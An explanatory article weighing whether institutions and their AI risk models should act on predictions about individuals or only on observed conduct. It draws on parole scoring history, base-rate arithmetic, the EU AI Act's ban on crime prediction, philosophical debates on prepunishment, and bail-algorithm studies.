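# Should AI systems act on predictions about a person's future, or only on observed facts?

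## What it means to act on a prediction about a person

Acting on a prediction about a person means treating them a certain way because of something they will probably do, suffer or want. A judge does this when refusing bail because a defendant might offend before trial, and an insurer does it whenever it prices a policy. People disagreed about whether institutions should act on such predictions before software was involved. Many institutions now get the prediction from a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to a new person.

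Suppose an employer is deciding whether to bar a man from the office. The employer might do so because the man told a colleague he was going to hurt their manager. Or the employer might rely on a risk score from software that compared his age, work history and sick leave with those of other employees and found that people like him have often turned violent. In both cases the employer is worried about an assault that hasn't happened. But the threat is something the man did, whereas he could have received the score without ever behaving aggressively.

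### Facts, inferences and predictions

The threat is an observed fact, which means it has already happened and others can check it. The colleague can describe it, and the man can deny it or explain that he was joking. A prediction is a probability that someone assigns to a future event in a person's life, such as an arrest, an illness or a later choice. An inference about the present falls between the two. It is a conclusion about something that is already true or false but that nobody has seen directly. An employer might conclude from a man's messages that he already owns a gun, or a chatbot might guess from a user's writing that she is thirteen. Either guess may be wrong, but the man already does or doesn't own a gun, and a birth certificate would settle the girl's age.

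Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue in *The Prediction Society* that privacy law is wrong to group predictions with other inferences, because a person cannot show that a prediction is false until the event has happened or failed to happen. Someone with the wrong age on file can ask for a correction, but a man predicted to hit someone at the office next year cannot prove that he won't. If his employer bars him and he hits nobody that year, neither of them learns whether he would have done so had he been allowed in.

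*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two policing programs. One uses historical crime data to forecast where crime will occur, and the other scans camera footage after someone reports a violent crime. The second is diagnostic, meaning that it draws conclusions about an event that has already happened. Both programs make mistakes, and both send officers to much the same neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues find the camera system fairer, though they also think a blanket distinction between predictive and diagnostic tools is too crude.

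In practice, people turn predictions about someone into statements about what that person already is, without noticing. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) describes how an official who sees a calculated probability of reoffending above some cut-off can come to think "this is a dangerous person". The probability doesn't justify that conclusion. As Stevenson and Cox (2026) point out in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, "high risk" might mean a 45% chance of arrest within a year, which could result from the person's character or from their situation. In their example, a starving man left alone with somebody else's sandwich is at high risk of theft, and the sensible response is to feed him.

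### From old records to an action

The steps of a prediction-based decision are easiest to follow when they can be worked through by hand, as in the method for forecasting parole violations that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes the method in detail. Burgess started with records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons, which covered 21 items about each man (type of offence, number of associates, nationality and so on) and how his parole had turned out. In the model he built from these records, a man earned one point for each category he belonged to whose members had violated parole less often than average. His total was his score, and a table gave the violation rate for men with similar scores. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with four or fewer.

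A parole board still had to pick a threshold, the predicted probability above which it acts, and decide what the action would be. A board that refused parole to anyone whose risk was above 50% would have held 110 of the 1,000 men in Burgess's table. With a threshold of 40% it would have held 397, because the largest group in the table, 287 men with seven to nine points, had a violation rate of 43.9%. About 161 of those 287 had kept to the terms of their parole. The board couldn't work out the correct threshold from the records alone, because it depends on how bad it is to hold a man who would have behaved, compared with releasing one who won't.

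Modern models use far more data and learn their own weights, but the sequence is the same, and people make value judgments at every step, starting with which outcome to predict. Burgess counted minor and major violations separately, and if only the major ones matter, the risk of those 287 men drops from 44% to 29%. Police forces that want to predict crime usually have to predict arrests instead, since nobody has a record of all crime, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that officers can be selective about whom they arrest. The chapter also describes a case from American health care in which a company trained a model to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they got less care, so the model underestimated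 how much they would gain from extra help.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight cases, most of which have the same gap between what an institution wants to know and what its model predicts. Six of the eight are below.

| System | What the institution wants to know | What the model predicts | What the institution then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release, or the amount of bail |
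| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate the family |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Navigate | Dropping out of college | For example, enrolment the next autumn | Whether to offer the student help |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Whether to give the patient a place in a programme for high-risk patients |
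| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | An assessment that the person is at high risk | Whether to ask for a welfare check |

The last row is an odd one, since the thing the model predicts is somebody's assessment and not a suicide.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that a prediction model cannot be unfair in itself, because only decisions change anyone's life. They hold that the modeller's job is to supply an undistorted probability, and that whoever acts on it is responsible for fairness. They are right about thresholds, since two banks with the same estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying may reasonably decide differently if they charge different interest or follow different strategies. Their argument fits the health-care case less well, because the choice of what to predict did the damage before any hospital had set a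 threshold. They partly concede this, since in their scheme the decision-maker tells the modeller what to predict.

The choice of action may matter most. A forecast can lead to an offer, a warning, a refusal, surveillance or detention. The same probability that would be a poor reason to lock a man up could be a good reason to offer him a job interview, because the punitive use imposes a burden on him and the supportive use gives him something he may want. Most of the table concerns predictions of conduct or health, but institutions also have reason to forecast capacity, such as whether a woman with early dementia will still be able to manage her money in two years, and later preference, such as whether a patient will come to regret an operation.

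Many automated decisions involve no forecast about a person. Wang and colleagues exclude software that applies a fixed eligibility rule for welfare, programs that imitate how teachers graded past essays, and crime forecasts about places. To show what changes when a forecast replaces a rule, they imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a driving test and a risk model, both of which applicants must pass. The state expects to cut accidents among teenagers by 15% while licensing 10% more of them. Neighbourhood and wealth then turn out to be strong predictors of accidents. The age limit was blunt, but everyone knew in advance how it would apply to them. Under the new system, families can't tell when a child will be allowed to drive, and teenagers who fail don't know what they would need to change.

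### What a flag is worth

Suppose the employer's software covers 100,000 people, and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100 people, will assault somebody at work within the year. The proportion of a population to whom the predicted event happens is called the base rate. The software is good by ordinary standards. It correctly flags 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else.

It therefore flags 90 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 people, which adds 4,995 false positives, or people flagged for an event that would not have happened. The employer gets a list of 5,085 names, of which 90 are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people to whom the event happens, is 1.8%.

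The vendor could truthfully advertise that its product catches nine attackers in ten, but a manager who took that to mean that a flagged man has a 90% chance of attacking someone would overestimate the risk about fiftyfold. The flag raises the man's probability from 0.1% to 1.8%. That increase might well justify offering all 5,085 flagged employees a confidential talk with a counsellor, but it is hard to see how it could justify suspending them. The probability stays low mostly because the base rate is low. If one employee in ten were going to attack somebody, software with the same error rates would be right about two flagged people in three.

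A forecast given as a probability can also be calibrated, which means that among people given a risk of 30%, the event happens to about 30%. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a model that gave all 100,000 employees a risk of 0.1% would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A model can also become less calibrated over time. Schuessler reports that 1,108 men released in Illinois in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often than the state's 1938 table predicted, by about 13% on average. Using a model in a new place can cause larger errors. American courts use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, built on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues note that in some of the places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so courts detain people whose real risk is far lower than their score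 suggests.

### A short history

Hornell Hart proposed scoring candidates for parole in 1923, five years before Burgess published his table, and Illinois prisons began using Burgess's method in 1933. Historians disagree about Burgess's aims. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, presents him as arguing for a more liberal parole system. Stevenson and Cox point to his membership of the American Eugenics Society and to items such as "mental age", and read the score as a ranking of men by a criminal tendency that the authorities took to be more or less fixed. Both readings could be true, since Burgess was defending parole when many people wanted to abolish it, and he did so partly by arguing that it kept habitual criminals in prison for longer.

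The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared the judgment of professionals with simple formulas across about 20 studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formulas did as well or better in every one. Grove and Meehl's later count of 136 studies found 64 in favour of the formula, 64 roughly even and 8 in favour of the professional. Meehl also had to answer the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so: he certainly will or certainly won't, and the causes lie in his own life. Meehl agreed that every case is unique but still thought the counting useful. Recht points out that the comparisons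 used questions with a short list of possible answers and scored predictions on averages, conditions under which statistical rules are designed to do well.

Two years after Meehl's book, Philip K. Dick published "The Minority Report", a story in which three mutants foresee all crime and the police arrest people who have not yet done anything. Later critics compared real prediction systems to the story, which is misleading in one respect, because no real system predicts that accurately. Risk scores spread slowly at first, and Illinois was the only state using one for parole until the 1960s. Stevenson and Cox now count more than 1,000 American counties that use them in bail decisions and at least 27 states that use them in sentencing. Machine learning has extended the same method to lending, hiring, insurance, medicine and child protection.

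### Four views

On one view, an institution may burden people only for what they have done, because someone who has not yet acted can still choose otherwise. Defenders of forecasting answer that any decision about the future relies on some forecast, often an official's own, less accurate judgment, so officials should use the most accurate forecast available and openly weigh the harm that errors would cause. Others care more about how a probability is used than where it comes from, and would let institutions predict to help people but not to punish them. A fourth group would give the forecast to the person it concerns and let that person decide what to do.

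## The case for judging people only on what they have done

The strictest view is that an institution should never burden a person for something they have not done, even if there is good reason to predict that they will do it. European legislators put a version of this view in Recital 42 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. In the recitals, the opening paragraphs of an EU law, legislators give their reasons for it. Here they cite the presumption of innocence and write that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", not on behaviour that an AI system predicts solely from characteristics such as nationality, level of debt, number of children or type of car.

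This view still allows people to act before harm occurs. Attempted murder is a crime even when nobody gets hurt, and the employer in the earlier example could bar the man for his threat, but not for his risk score.

The presumption of innocence supports the view less directly than it seems. In court, it requires the prosecution to prove its accusation. A forecast doesn't accuse anyone of a past crime, so there is no accusation to prove, and the EU's directive on the presumption protects people only once they are suspects or defendants. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accept that the AI Act applies earlier, before any investigation has begun. Protecting people at that stage requires a broader principle, that the state should treat each person as someone who will obey the law until they give it a reason to think otherwise.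 Most philosophical arguments for the view are attempts to justify that principle.

### What the AI Act bans

A recital explains a law but isn't binding. The binding rule is Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, which bans selling, deploying or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. The Commission counts it as profiling when police use old cases to describe a typical offender and then apply that description to a particular person. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal commentaries, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

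The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. If police combine a profile with other evidence, the assessment may be legal, though the Commission wants the additions to be "real, substantial and meaningful" so that nobody can avoid the rule by adding something trivial. The ban also explicitly exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they have taken part in dark-web chats about buying guns. Investigators may then use an AI system that combines crime locations with records of the suspects' number plates.

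The Commission's other examples include these:

| Use | What the system draws on | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Police predict terrorism | Age, nationality, address, type of car, marital status | Banned |
| A tax office looks for criminal tax fraud | Dual nationality, place of birth, number of children, inferred data | Normally banned |
| Police rate children's risk of future violence or theft | Risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents | Probably banned |
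| A judge decides whether to detain a defendant before trial | Criminal histories in similar cases, age group, social behaviour, income, employment | Allowed |
| An official decides on a prisoner's early release | A profile that supports a human assessment of past offences and behaviour | Allowed |
| Police decide where to patrol | Past crime rates by area, street maps | Allowed |

The example about detention before trial is hard to reconcile with the recital. In the robbery case, the verifiable facts concern the same crime that the police are trying to prevent. At a bail hearing, however, the defendant is accused of one offence, while the system estimates his chance of committing another. The evidence about the first offence brings the system within the exception, and his income and employment status can then count towards detaining him. The Commission reasons that the system only assists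 a judge, who has other material to consider. This safeguard is useful, but a judge who detains a man because people with his income and job history often reoffend isn't judging him on his actual behaviour.

The ban also leaves out most of the predictions that institutions make about people. It covers only criminal offences, not minor administrative ones, so it doesn't apply to a forecast that someone will default on a loan, fall ill or drop out of college. The whole Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security. The ban mostly doesn't apply to private firms unless they are working for the police or are legally required to look for criminals, as banks are with money laundering. The Commission exempts a business that profiles customers for its own safety or financial protection, if any connection with crime is incidental. It is unclear whether an employer could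 rely on this exemption to buy the violence-prediction software in the earlier example, since the software's whole purpose is to predict assaults.

The rule is easiest to apply to crude systems. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur illustrates it with police software that predicts riots or terrorism from biometric data alone, such as facial features. The tools that courts and probation services already use, which draw heavily on criminal records, are much more likely to be legal.

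### What changed in 2026

In 2026, the European Union amended Article 5 of the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people. It left the rule on crime prediction unchanged.

The amendment also delays safeguards for the systems that Article 5(1)(d) allows. The Act classes crime-prediction tools outside the ban as high-risk if they are meant for law enforcement, and requires trained overseers with the authority to question the output and stop using it. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a tool can avoid the ban because it only supports a human decision, even though the Act's rules meant to give the human a real part in that decision are not yet in force. Data-protection law and criminal procedure still apply.

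Enforcement has hardly begun. About a year after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced action under any of them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted in March that the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states, although governments were due to name them by August 2025. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) recorded that most of the governments consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had so little experience of applying it. The Commission dates the start of enforcement to August 2026, a year later than the Future of Privacy Forum does. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, then announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)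 that it had completed its first inspections, including some in the telemarketing industry. No regulator appears to have used Article 5(1)(d) against a crime-prediction system yet.

Other rules have had more effect. The Commission's guidelines mention OxRec, a tool that estimates reoffending risk for the Dutch probation service, as an example of the opportunities crime prediction offers the authorities. The Dutch justice ministry has since told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it, as the crime prediction instalment of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes. An investigation had found that OxRec, which the service used about 44,000 times a year, misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and risked discriminating. A better tool could avoid all these faults, but someone who believes people should be judged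 on their actual behaviour would still object to it.

### Desert and the freedom to do otherwise

One objection to acting on predictions is based on desert, meaning what a person merits because of something they did. A thief doesn't deserve punishment until he has stolen something. Anyone who detains a man to prevent a crime therefore needs another justification, usually that other people will be safer. The man loses his liberty for their safety, although he has done nothing that obliges him to give it up. In *Doing Justice* (1976), the criminologist Andrew von Hirsch argued from desert that judges should base sentences on the seriousness of the crime instead of forecasts. At about that time, Maine and California stopped letting parole boards choose the release date of most new prisoners. Fixed sentences can be harsh, but a prison can carry them out without predicting parole violations, as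 Burgess's table did.

Desert explains less about measures not intended as punishment, such as surveillance or refusing bail. Several writers object on grounds of agency instead, meaning a person's capacity to decide what to do. In *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), Barbara Underwood raised the concern that predicting someone's behaviour treats them as a predictable object and so fails to respect their autonomy. In *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability* (1991), David Wasserman made the related argument that a jury that convicts a man because he or people like him have often offended before ignores his capacity to depart from his own past and from the people around him.

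In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* (2020), Amit Pundik argues that a court can't consistently blame someone for an act while inferring from their circumstances or character that they did it. Blaming them, he argues, assumes that they chose the act freely, so their circumstances and character hadn't settled the choice in advance. The inference assumes that those factors did help to settle it. Fingerprints don't raise this problem, because they result from the act, whatever led the person to choose it. Pundik's argument depends on his account of freedom, and many philosophers think that a free choice can be perfectly predictable. The argument also concerns blame, so it is weaker against an institution that wants to restrain someone without blaming them.

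The philosopher Carissa Véliz has applied the agency argument to AI. In a 2021 essay for *Wired*, she objected that forecasting people's behaviour as we forecast the weather treats them like things. If a bank refuses someone a loan because it thinks it knows their future, they have no chance to prove the prediction wrong. Her book *Prophecy* (2026) applies this criticism to both ancient oracles and modern algorithms, and presents predictions about people as a way of exercising power over them.

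One objection is that societies do restrain some people who have done nothing wrong, such as carriers of dangerous infections. The legal philosopher Alec Walen replies in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011) that competent adults are entitled to a presumption that they will obey the law, which they can lose for a time by committing a serious crime. Isolating a carrier doesn't disregard a choice she could make, because she can't decide to stop being infectious, whereas a man who might commit an assault can decide not to. This seems to be the most workable version of the view, because it explains why a state might restrain a convicted murderer on the basis of a forecast but not his law-abiding neighbour with the same score. However, it still allows the state to act on predictions about people with serious convictions.

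### Punishing people before the crime

The criminologist Lucia Zedner took the word "pre-crime" from Philip K. Dick's story. In *Pre-crime and Post-criminology?* (2007), she used it to describe criminal justice shifting from mostly responding to wrongs after people commit them to trying to stop them in advance. One drawback is that a suspect's main protections come with a charge and a trial. If the authorities watch or restrict someone because of what he may do, they have no past event to prove, and he may never get to contest their evidence before a jury. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), however, Zedner and Andrew Ashworth accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, and ask what limits and safeguards should apply when it uses coercion to do so.

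Philosophers have tested the same intuition on a simpler case, in which the authorities punish someone in advance for a crime that everyone knows he will commit. Christopher New's *Time and Punishment* (1992) imagines a driver in Alaska who tells a policeman that he is going to break the speed limit the next day. The policeman knows that this is true and that he won't be able to punish the driver afterwards, so he fines him in advance. The driver pays, and then he speeds. New could find nothing wrong with this, since the driver gets the penalty he deserves for an offence he really commits. On New's account, we normally wait until after the crime because we can't be sure beforehand that there will be one.

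Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that the driver can still change his mind. Respecting him as a moral agent means leaving him that chance until the last moment, even if we are sure he won't take it. New answered that if the policeman truly knows what will happen, acting on that knowledge takes nothing away from the driver.

In *Determinism and Prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky used the idea of punishing people before they commit a crime to challenge compatibilists, who believe that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Suppose earlier causes have determined that a woman will commit a murder next year, and somebody could know this for certain. Compatibilists think she will be fully responsible for it. She is therefore certain to deserve punishment, and Smilansky argues that compatibilists have no principled reason to wait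 until she has killed someone. Almost everybody finds punishing her now outrageous, so he concludes that compatibilism is further from ordinary morality than its supporters say.

Compatibilists can fairly reply that the woman is innocent today. Even if her future is determined, she hasn't acted yet, so they can agree that it is wrong to punish her. They can also say that she is able to refrain, in the sense that she would refrain if she decided to. Smilansky would answer that this ability has little value when we know she won't use it. Whether he is right matters less for real institutions than it might seem, because even New's argument requires knowledge of what she will do, and a real risk score gives only a probability. But the dispute does separate opponents of prediction who would drop their objection if forecasts became good enough from those who wouldn't.

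### People can be predictable and still choose

The main reply to the agency argument is that people can be predictable and still choose. David Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that if an honest and wealthy friend visited him, he would no more expect the friend to stab him for his silver inkstand than expect the house to fall down. The friend is still free, because Hume's prediction rests on knowing what the friend values, and most people would take such a prediction as a compliment. A predicted risk of 30% leaves even more room for choice, since everyone with that score could still be deciding for themselves.

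This reply defeats the claim that prediction is disrespectful in itself. Defenders of the view can accept that and object instead to the burden that acting on predictions places on people. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave them a good argument in essays collected as *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). When the law punishes only people who choose to break it, everyone has some control over what the state does to them and can plan their lives knowing that officials will mostly leave them alone if they keep to the rules. A system that detains people on a forecast takes that control away, because someone can choose to obey the law, do so, and still be detained. The teenagers in Wang and colleagues' driving example face a milder form of this problem.

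Hart's argument depends partly on forecasts being wrong, but not on any theory of free will. If forecasts were never wrong, anyone who was going to obey the law would escape detention, much as they do now. But if the state detained a group whose risk is 45%, 55 of every 100 people detained would be innocent, and none of them could have avoided it by behaving well. The objection is therefore strong against any forecast that is often wrong about individuals, but would weaken if predictions became nearly perfect. It is also weaker when people know the rules in advance and can control the conduct that determines their score. For example, an insurer that charges drivers more for speeding is making a prediction, but drivers can avoid the higher charge by slowing down.

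Burdening people only for what they have done leaves some victims unprotected. The victim of a foreseeable assault didn't choose it either. Supporters of the view have to accept that some preventable crimes will happen, though they can reduce the number by acting on threats and attempts, and by changing places instead of restricting people, for example with better street lighting.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

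In January 2023 the British government began a project to predict who might commit murder. The prime minister's office commissioned it, and the Ministry of Justice ran it with the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and the Metropolitan Police. Most of what the public knows about it comes from documents that the civil liberties group Statewatch obtained through freedom of information requests and published with *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. Britain is outside the EU, so the AI Act's ban doesn't apply there.

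Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch reports that these included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. Officials disputed this in the *Guardian*, saying the project used data only on people with at least one conviction. The documents also list health data on mental illness, addiction, self-harm, suicide and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power".

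The Ministry of Justice describes the work as research. It told Statewatch that it aimed to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide" (Desmarais, 2025) and to see how useful various datasets would be. It has renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to the *Guardian* article reproduced in Statewatch's *Media coverage*. But the ministry's documents refer to the system's "future operationalisation", which suggests that officials intended more than a study. In October 2024 the ministry refused a new request for information because the project's status had changed too little, and added that it had carried out no internal reviews. No announcement since April 2025 seems to show whether the ministry has abandoned the system, is still developing it or has started to use it.

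The ministry already uses predictions of this kind for less serious crimes. Ministry sources presented the homicide project as an extension of existing tools, according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*. One of these tools, the Offender Assessment System, dates from 2001 and informs decisions about sentencing and prison management. The ministry completed 9,420 reoffending assessments in one week in January, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, and planned to replace the system in 2026.

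Someone who holds the strict view would condemn the homicide project even if its predictions were accurate. A person who has harmed himself has done nothing to anyone else, and counting this against him in a score would mean treating an illness as a step towards murder. If the officials are right that everyone in the data has a conviction, Walen's version of the view might permit some restrictions on those who have committed serious violence, but it would not permit them for someone whose only conviction is for shoplifting, whatever their score.

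## The case for following the best available forecast

Defenders of forecasting point out that officials already act on predictions, with or without software, because they have to decide before they can know the outcome. A judge setting bail guesses whether the defendant will return to court. A triage nurse guesses which patients can safely wait, and a child-protection worker who takes a call about a family guesses whether a child will come to harm if nobody visits.

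Defenders of following the best available forecast are mostly consequentialists about public decisions, who judge a decision by its likely results. They count both the harm that detention does to an innocent man and the harm that releasing a man might do to a victim. They see no moral difference between a probability based on a man's own threat and an equally accurate one based on other people's records. They argue that an official who refuses to use a statistical forecast will rely on his own unrecorded one, which is usually less accurate. Grove and Meehl's count of studies supports the claim about accuracy.

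### Refusing to predict is also a prediction

Bail is the standard example. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes American hearings that last two to five minutes, in which judges assess each defendant's chances of fleeing or getting arrested again. People find such predictions extremely difficult, and Rambachan and Ludwig think that even experienced judges do (*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, 2024).

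A judge who distrusts predictions about defendants and refuses to make one still has to release the defendant or hold him. Either decision implies a judgment about whether his risk is low enough to accept. Because she never states her estimate of that risk, the defendant's lawyer can't dispute it, and nobody can later check her estimates against what the defendants did.

Legislators can write a rule that doesn't depend on any estimate about the individual. Since 2019, most people facing misdemeanour charges in Harris County, Texas, have had the right to be released promptly without a hearing, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. Some cases, such as repeat drunk driving and family violence, still go before a judge. A Kentucky programme automatically released people arrested for low-level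 offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that it cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on new arrests.

A consequentialist can correctly reply that whoever chose the exceptions in Harris County was predicting that those cases carry more risk. But that forecast is about a category of cases. It shows that institutions must predict what their policies will do, which they can often do without scoring each person. Kentucky's results are a good reason to compare scores with simple rules as well as with unaided judges.

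### How sure an official needs to be

Consequentialists have a formula for setting the threshold. Let p be the probability that the event will happen if the official does nothing. If it was going to happen, acting gains B. If it wasn't, acting costs C. Doing nothing counts as zero, so on average acting is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the rule, which is to act when

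p > C / (B + C)

If an offer of help uses 1 unit of resources and prevents a harm of 10, a needed offer gains 9 and an unnecessary one wastes 1. The offer is then worth making when the chance that it is needed is above 1/10, or 10%. The threshold is higher for punishment if punishing someone who would have done nothing is ten times as bad as failing to stop someone who would have offended. A mistaken punishment then loses 10 and a correct one gains 1, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The ten-to-one ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

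A man with a 30% risk falls between these thresholds. Offering him help is worth 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 units on average, while punishing him is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.7. A harsher act has a larger C, so the rule itself requires more certainty before an official may do it. The same arithmetic applies to the employer whose software correctly flagged 90 people and wrongly flagged 4,995. Offering everyone on the list a talk with a counsellor makes sense if preventing one assault is worth more than about 55 unnecessary conversations, but suspending them all makes sense only if preventing one assault is worth suspending about 55 harmless people.

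Someone who thinks people should answer only for what they have done will say that 91% isn't enough. If a state detained people at exactly that threshold, one in every eleven detainees would be innocent, and on the strict view no benefit to others can make up for that. The consequentialist can respond by raising C, the harm of a wrongful detention relative to that of a missed offender. If C is 1,000, the threshold becomes 99.9%. No real score provides that much certainty about anyone, so the two sides would then agree about almost every case, though they would disagree again if forecasts became good enough.

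The formula doesn't supply the values of B and C. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, points out that strict and lenient judges may simply prefer different errors. As with Burgess's parole table, the data can't show which judges are right. Defenders of forecasting still prefer a written threshold, because officials then have to reveal how they weigh the two errors.

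B also depends on whether the action works, which a risk score doesn't measure. If the offer of help prevents the harm only half the time, it gains 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 units on average, and the threshold doubles to 20%. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to bail by dividing defendants into four types. Some would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail prevents a crime only among a third group, who would be rearrested without it but not with it. There may also be people who would be rearrested only if the judge imposed bail. An ordinary score measures the risk without bail, so a judge can't tell from it whether bail would stop a high-risk defendant from being rearrested.

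In medicine, it can be dangerous to act on a forecast of low risk without asking whether treatment is what keeps the risk low. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. These patients did well because doctors usually put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the forecast to decide who needed less attention would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

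Some researchers now test whether acting on a forecast helps, as well as whether the forecast is accurate. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County, where a model ranks people by risk each month and a mobile crisis team contacts 100 of them. The researchers choose these people from high, medium and low risk tiers, don't tell the team which tier each person is in, and compare them with a control group. This should show whether outreach does more good for the people at highest risk, which a county needs to know before it spends money on them.

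### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence for following forecasts comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court. State law required judges to base bail decisions on whether a defendant would return, so at least officially, the judges and the model were predicting the same thing.

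Judges had jailed some of the people the model would have released, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records is risky, because a judge may have noticed something that wasn't in the records.

The researchers avoided much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release was known. They then used the model to choose which of these people to jail, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. Both judges had seen similar defendants, so any difference in crime came from which additional people were jailed. For defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume outcomes, and checked how their results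 changed under different assumptions.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a 2018 study of bail decisions, found in simulations that following the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime fell too. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

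The study also suggested that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and were too hard on low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than taking the riskiest of the remaining defendants first. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges themselves, presumably because it was more consistent.

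Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same data in which Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges value. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes gave better results, but whether replacing all of their decisions would help depended on how one weighs the two kinds of error.

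### What happened when courts used scores

The 2018 results assume that the model decides, but in real courts judges see a score and can ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab built an algorithm for New York City, which two of the bail study's researchers later described (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021). In late 2019 the city introduced an updated score called the Release Assessment. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared its recommendations with judges' decisions at 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended release without bail or supervision for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, but in only 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent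 ones.

Goh and colleagues think that judges should follow the score more often. Among people who were recommended for release and released, 90% attended every court date. Judges also gave extra weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score had already taken into account, and this widened racial gaps in who was released. However, the 90% covers only people whom judges released, and those whom judges held against the recommendation might have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues worked to fill this same gap in the data. Goh and colleagues also couldn't tell whether judges had looked at the score.

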